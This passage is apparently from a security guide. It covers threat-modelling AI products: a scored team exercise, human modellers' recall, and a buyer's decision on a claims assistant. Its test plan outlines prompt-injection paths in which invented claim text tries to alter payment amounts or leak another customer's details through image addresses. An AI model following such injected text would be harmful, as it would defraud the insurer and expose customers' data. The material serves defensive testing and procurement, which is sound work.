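The organiser first has to choose a product with a reliable answer key. McKinsey's client agent is unsuitable because nobody has published its design, and Zenity's copy of it contains guesses. Lilli is better documented, but much of the detail comes from CodeWall's disputed account.

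Presto Voice, the drive-through ordering product, is a better choice because the SEC's order of January 2025 can serve as the answer key, and the SEC had no product to sell. That document covers little beyond how the product takes customers' orders, so the organiser should add Presto's disclosures from November and December 2023 to the key. The case is useful for testing whether a team can infer components, but less useful for prompt injection. A second session could use Apache Magpie instead, with the project page as the evidence and the maintainers' threat model as the key.

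The organiser saves copies of Presto's press releases and filings from before June 2023 in a folder. In the brief, the organiser asks each team to describe Presto Voice as it worked in restaurants in May 2023 and to advise an invented restaurant chain on whether to buy it.

| Time | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Brief and rules | Roles agreed |
| 0:20–1:00 | Read the folder | Evidence log |
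| 1:00–1:40 | Infer the components | List with a label and a probability for each |
| 1:40–1:50 | Break | – |
| 1:50–2:30 | Draw the diagram and look for harms | Diagram and three attack paths |
| 2:30–2:50 | Advise the chain | Five questions for the vendor and a recommendation |
| 2:50–3:00 | Hand in | Final copy, with no later changes |
| 3:00–3:40 | Score against the key | Scores for each team |
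| 3:40–4:00 | Discuss the errors | Changes to the team's method |

Teams of four work well, with one person for each of these roles:

- The reader keeps the evidence log and checks every quotation.
- The modeller lists the components and draws the diagram.
- The attacker starts from the harms and traces paths back to someone outside.
- The sceptic looks for another design that fits the evidence for each component marked "implied".

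For Presto Voice, the sceptic has the most valuable role. Nearly every sentence in the folder is consistent with a person typing the orders on a hidden screen. The exceptions are the claims that no person takes the orders, and the sceptic should ask how reliable those claims are.

The organiser keeps the answer key and marks the results with a second scorer. At least two teams should work separately, because comparing their lists shows which components are easy to miss. Anyone who recognises the case should join the scorers.

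Participants use only the folder. They may not search the web, where they would quickly find the SEC's order, or ask a language model, whose training data may include it.

Participants also may not interact with any live system, including the vendor's website, chat window, support address and phone lines. They may not order food at a drive-through to hear who answers. The rule applies even if the action seems harmless, because the exercise should teach people to notice when reading turns into testing. Anyone who breaks it by accident tells the organiser, who records what happened and, if necessary, informs the company.

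For a real product, the team would expand its notes into a longer document. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* recommends a threat profile that describes the architecture, ranks threats by severity and probability, gives realistic attack scenarios and proposes specific mitigations. The team can write a short version of the first three in half a day.

### Scoring the inferences

Suppose the organiser's key has 15 components. One team names 12, and nine of them match the key. Two numbers summarise the result:

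- Precision is the share of the named components that are right: 9 / 12 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the real components that the team found: 9 / 15 = 0.60.

The team invented three parts and missed six. It needs both numbers because a team can easily improve one at the expense of the other. A team that correctly named only three obvious parts would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.20, while one that named 30 parts and matched 14 would have a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.93. A buyer should usually prefer the longer list, since a wrong guess adds one question for the vendor, but a missed component may leave an attack unnoticed.

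The organiser should settle three matters before scoring starts. The first is how closely an answer must match the key. "Call centre" should earn the point for remote workers who enter orders, and a team that splits one part into three should earn the point only once. The second is how to score parts that aren't in the key. The SEC described who took the orders but may not have described where Presto kept its logs, so if a team names a log store, the scorers can't mark it right or wrong and should leave it out of both calculations. The third is which few components matter most, because recall counts them all equally. The organiser should mark these, such as the people entering the orders and the outside supplier, and report separately whether each team found them.

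Next, the team checks whether the confidence labels matched the outcome. The labels are not probabilities, so the team also writes down a probability for each component. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Label | Components named | Right | Share right | Probability the team gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Implied | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Typical | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
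| Guess | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The team's probabilities added up to 9.4 correct components, and nine were correct, so overall the team was neither too confident nor too cautious. The mistake among the "stated" components stands out more. It might be software that enters orders without human help. The "stated" label was correct because Presto did claim this, but 0.95 was too high a probability for a claim that a company made while trying to sell the product.

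The Brier score penalises such errors. For each component, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the probability and squares the result, then averages over all components. Lower scores are better. This team scores 0.18, hardly better than the 0.19 it would have scored by giving every component a probability of 0.75. The one wrong "stated" component accounts for 0.90 of the total squared error of 2.13, more than two-fifths.

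Four "stated" components are too few to judge a team's habits. Even if 0.95 were the right probability for each, the team would get at least one wrong in nearly one exercise out of five. The organiser should combine results from several sessions before telling a team that it trusts press releases too much.

### How much human threat modellers miss

Other teams have also scored badly on recall. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how well master's students found threats with STRIDE. In the main part of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, using a document of about 50 pages that included architecture diagrams. Two experts decided which threats in a published catalogue applied to the system and then marked each team's report. They initially disagreed on fewer than four per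 cent of the 260 threats they reviewed.

| Measure | Average | Strongest team | Weakest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

About four in five of the threats students reported were correct, but they missed nearly two-thirds of those that applied. The average recall depends heavily on the strongest team, as the other nine averaged about 0.29. Spending longer was not associated with finding more correct threats. They rated each step as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers suspected that the students did not realise how much they had missed.

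The researchers repeated the study with 16 more students and a version of the system that had logins and access controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, though four teams are too few for firm conclusions.

These figures come from a study that its researchers call descriptive, because they did not vary the method to see what difference it made. The participants were students who analysed one system, and experienced professionals may do better. The experts counted omissions against a catalogue, so threats missing from the catalogue could not lower a team's recall. There have also been controlled experiments. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeats a 2018 comparison by Tuma and Scandariato, and notes that the study of the publishing system reports similar values for a version of STRIDE.

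An outside team is likely to miss more threats than the students did, because it has a launch post and a manual instead of 50 pages on the design. It will miss threats to components it never inferred, as well as some threats to components on its diagram. If its component recall is 0.60 and its threat recall on those components is 0.36, it would find about 22 per cent of the threats (0.60 × 0.36). This figure is only a rough warning, because it assumes that threats are spread evenly over the components and that the students' recall carries over to AI products.

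The study also suggests an easy improvement: two teams can list threats separately and then combine their lists. In the two categories with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service, the researchers found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. If two teams each find 36 per cent of the threats and their omissions are independent, their combined list contains 1 − 0.64², or 59 per cent, of the threats. The true gain would be smaller because some threats are harder for everyone to see, but two separate lists will still usually contain more threats than one list that a larger group writes together.

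The students produced about 1.2 correct threats per person per hour, counting the time to write them up but not the time to draw the diagram. At that rate, four people would produce about three in 40 minutes, so the exercise asks for three attack paths.

### Turning the threat model into a test plan

In a real engagement, the threat model gives testers a first draft of work they would otherwise do on paid time. Volkis' *AI Assessment Methodology*, a testing firm's handbook, begins by identifying the product's AI functions and how they interact with users and external services. The insurer can give testers its diagram with the confidence labels on it, so they know which arrows to check before relying on them.

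The insurer also has to decide what kind of test to buy. LevelBlue, a security company that sells penetration tests, recommends that an AI feature moving towards production first get an architecture-led test, in which testers work closely with the client on the design, and then a more adversarial red-team exercise. That order suits the insurer, which hasn't switched the assistant on yet and needs to know which settings are safe. It would learn more from a red-team exercise later, when there are employees and monitoring to test.

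| Path | Check first | Main test | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False payment | Which fields the assistant's account can change | Invented claims whose text tries to alter an amount | A change in the claims system's log |
| Leak through a picture | Whether the draft screen loads outside pictures | Invented claims that try to put another test customer's details in a picture's address | A request containing those details at the testers' own server |
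| Ordinary software flaws | Which endpoints accept requests without a login | Two test accounts that try to open each other's records | A record that the wrong account received |

The second column comes first because a quick answer there can make a long test unnecessary. If the claims system rejects every attempt by the assistant's account to change an amount, the testers can spend their time elsewhere. They can close a path on the version they tested once they have observed a rejection, but not if they have only inferred it.

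The third row is included because a threat model of an AI product tends to concentrate on the model. In one of Microsoft's cases, an AI application that processed video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could upload a malicious file and make the service access internal systems. The attack didn't require manipulating the model, and the fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the network. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, devansh complains about AI red teams that run a few prompt injection tests and claim success. An insurer can guard against this by reserving a fixed share of the testers' days for the third row.

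Van Tuyl tells testers to log inputs and outputs carefully and to try an attack several times. The plan should specify how many times. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, testers need 29 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works on one attempt in twenty, they need 59. Testers who made only five attempts would miss the one-in-ten attack more than half the time.

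Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance* teaches "deconfliction" alongside the rules of engagement. For the insurer, this means telling a few people in the fraud and security departments which claims are tests. Otherwise a fraud investigator may spend a week on an invented claimant, or the security department may dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise.

### The buyer's decision

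The threat model should end in a decision about the product, and rejecting it has to be a real option. The insurer's security team can compare the choices using its earlier estimates of expected loss, about £102,000 a year for the leak path and £120,000 for the false-payment path. Suppose the full assistant would save handlers time worth £180,000 a year and cost £70,000 in licence fees. All figures are illustrative.

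| Option | Time saved | Licence | Expected loss from the two paths | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy as offered | £180,000 | £70,000 | £222,000 | −£112,000 |
| Turn off memory of earlier cases | £120,000 | £70,000 | £120,000 | −£70,000 |
| Withdraw write access to claims | £140,000 | £70,000 | £102,000 | −£32,000 |
| Do both | £80,000 | £70,000 | £0 | +£10,000 |
| Withdraw write access, and confirm that drafts cannot leak data | £140,000 | £70,000 | £0 | +£70,000 |
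| Refuse | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Deploying the product as the vendor offers it is the worst choice in the table. Turning off both features gives a small gain, but the table counts only the two paths that the team found. Studies of human threat modellers suggest that the team has missed others, and one missed path with an expected loss of more than £10,000 would cancel the gain. The team should therefore treat turning off both features as roughly equal to refusing. The fifth option has a larger margin, but it is available only if testing or settings show that the draft screen blocks external images and that the assistant cannot send email.

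If the vendor does not let customers withdraw write access, the insurer should refuse. Even if the insurer confirmed that drafts cannot leak data and kept the memory of earlier cases, the expected loss from false payments would leave it £10,000 a year worse off. It should also refuse, or at least wait, if the vendor won't answer the questions that decide between the options and won't allow a test. The insurer could still buy a later version with narrower permissions, and telling the vendor why it refused may help bring one about.

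The insurer should put limits on tools and triggers ahead of the vendor's promises about filters. It should also give the assistant only the fields and mailboxes it needs, because Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model will reveal any private information in its input.

The insurer could separately narrow the trigger, though each way of doing so has drawbacks. Limiting the assistant to registered customers would stop many strangers but not a dishonest customer. Alternatively, a handler could start the assistant by clicking on a claim. The assistant might then run with that handler's permissions, so the insurer would not have to give it an account that works when nobody is signed in. The email would still be untrusted, and claims that arrive overnight would wait until morning.

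The team records its decision and the conditions it depends on. For the fifth option, the conditions would be that the assistant's account cannot write to claims, the draft screen blocks outside pictures, and the assistant has no permission to send email. Each condition needs an owner at the insurer, who checks it on a fixed date and after every update.

### When the vendor announces a new feature

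TryHackMe advises repeating the whole process for each new AI system, model update or agent feature. Drawing on Microsoft's experience, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new risks, and they recommend several rounds of testing and repair. But fully reviewing every release note would soon exhaust a small security team, so the team can first check whether the announcement adds an input, an output, a tool, a stored record or a new identity to the diagram. If it adds none of these and the vendor hasn't changed the model, a note in the evidence log is usually enough. If the model has changed, the team should repeat the tests it relied on for its decision.

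Suppose that six months after the insurer chose the fifth option, the vendor announces that the assistant "now answers simple claims by itself". In the diagram, the arrow for email that the assistant sends without a handler was labelled "guess", and for the new version that label changes to "stated". The updated administrator manual should show whether the feature needs a new permission or uses one that the insurer has already granted.

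With automatic replies, an attacker no longer needs a picture in a draft, because the assistant can put another customer's details directly in its reply. The leak path now depends on two uncertain links instead of three, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An open leak path would cost £200,000 a year, so the expected loss is £128,000, which is more than the £70,000 the insurer was gaining. The insurer should leave automatic replies switched off unless they save at least another £58,000 or it turns off the memory of earlier cases.

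An insurer that had turned off both features would be safer on this path, because the assistant would have no other customers' cases to put in a reply. The insurer would still have to check what else the assistant can read. If "your policy documents" turned out to mean customers' contracts, the new reply function could leak those instead, and the team's earlier question about the documents would become its top priority again.
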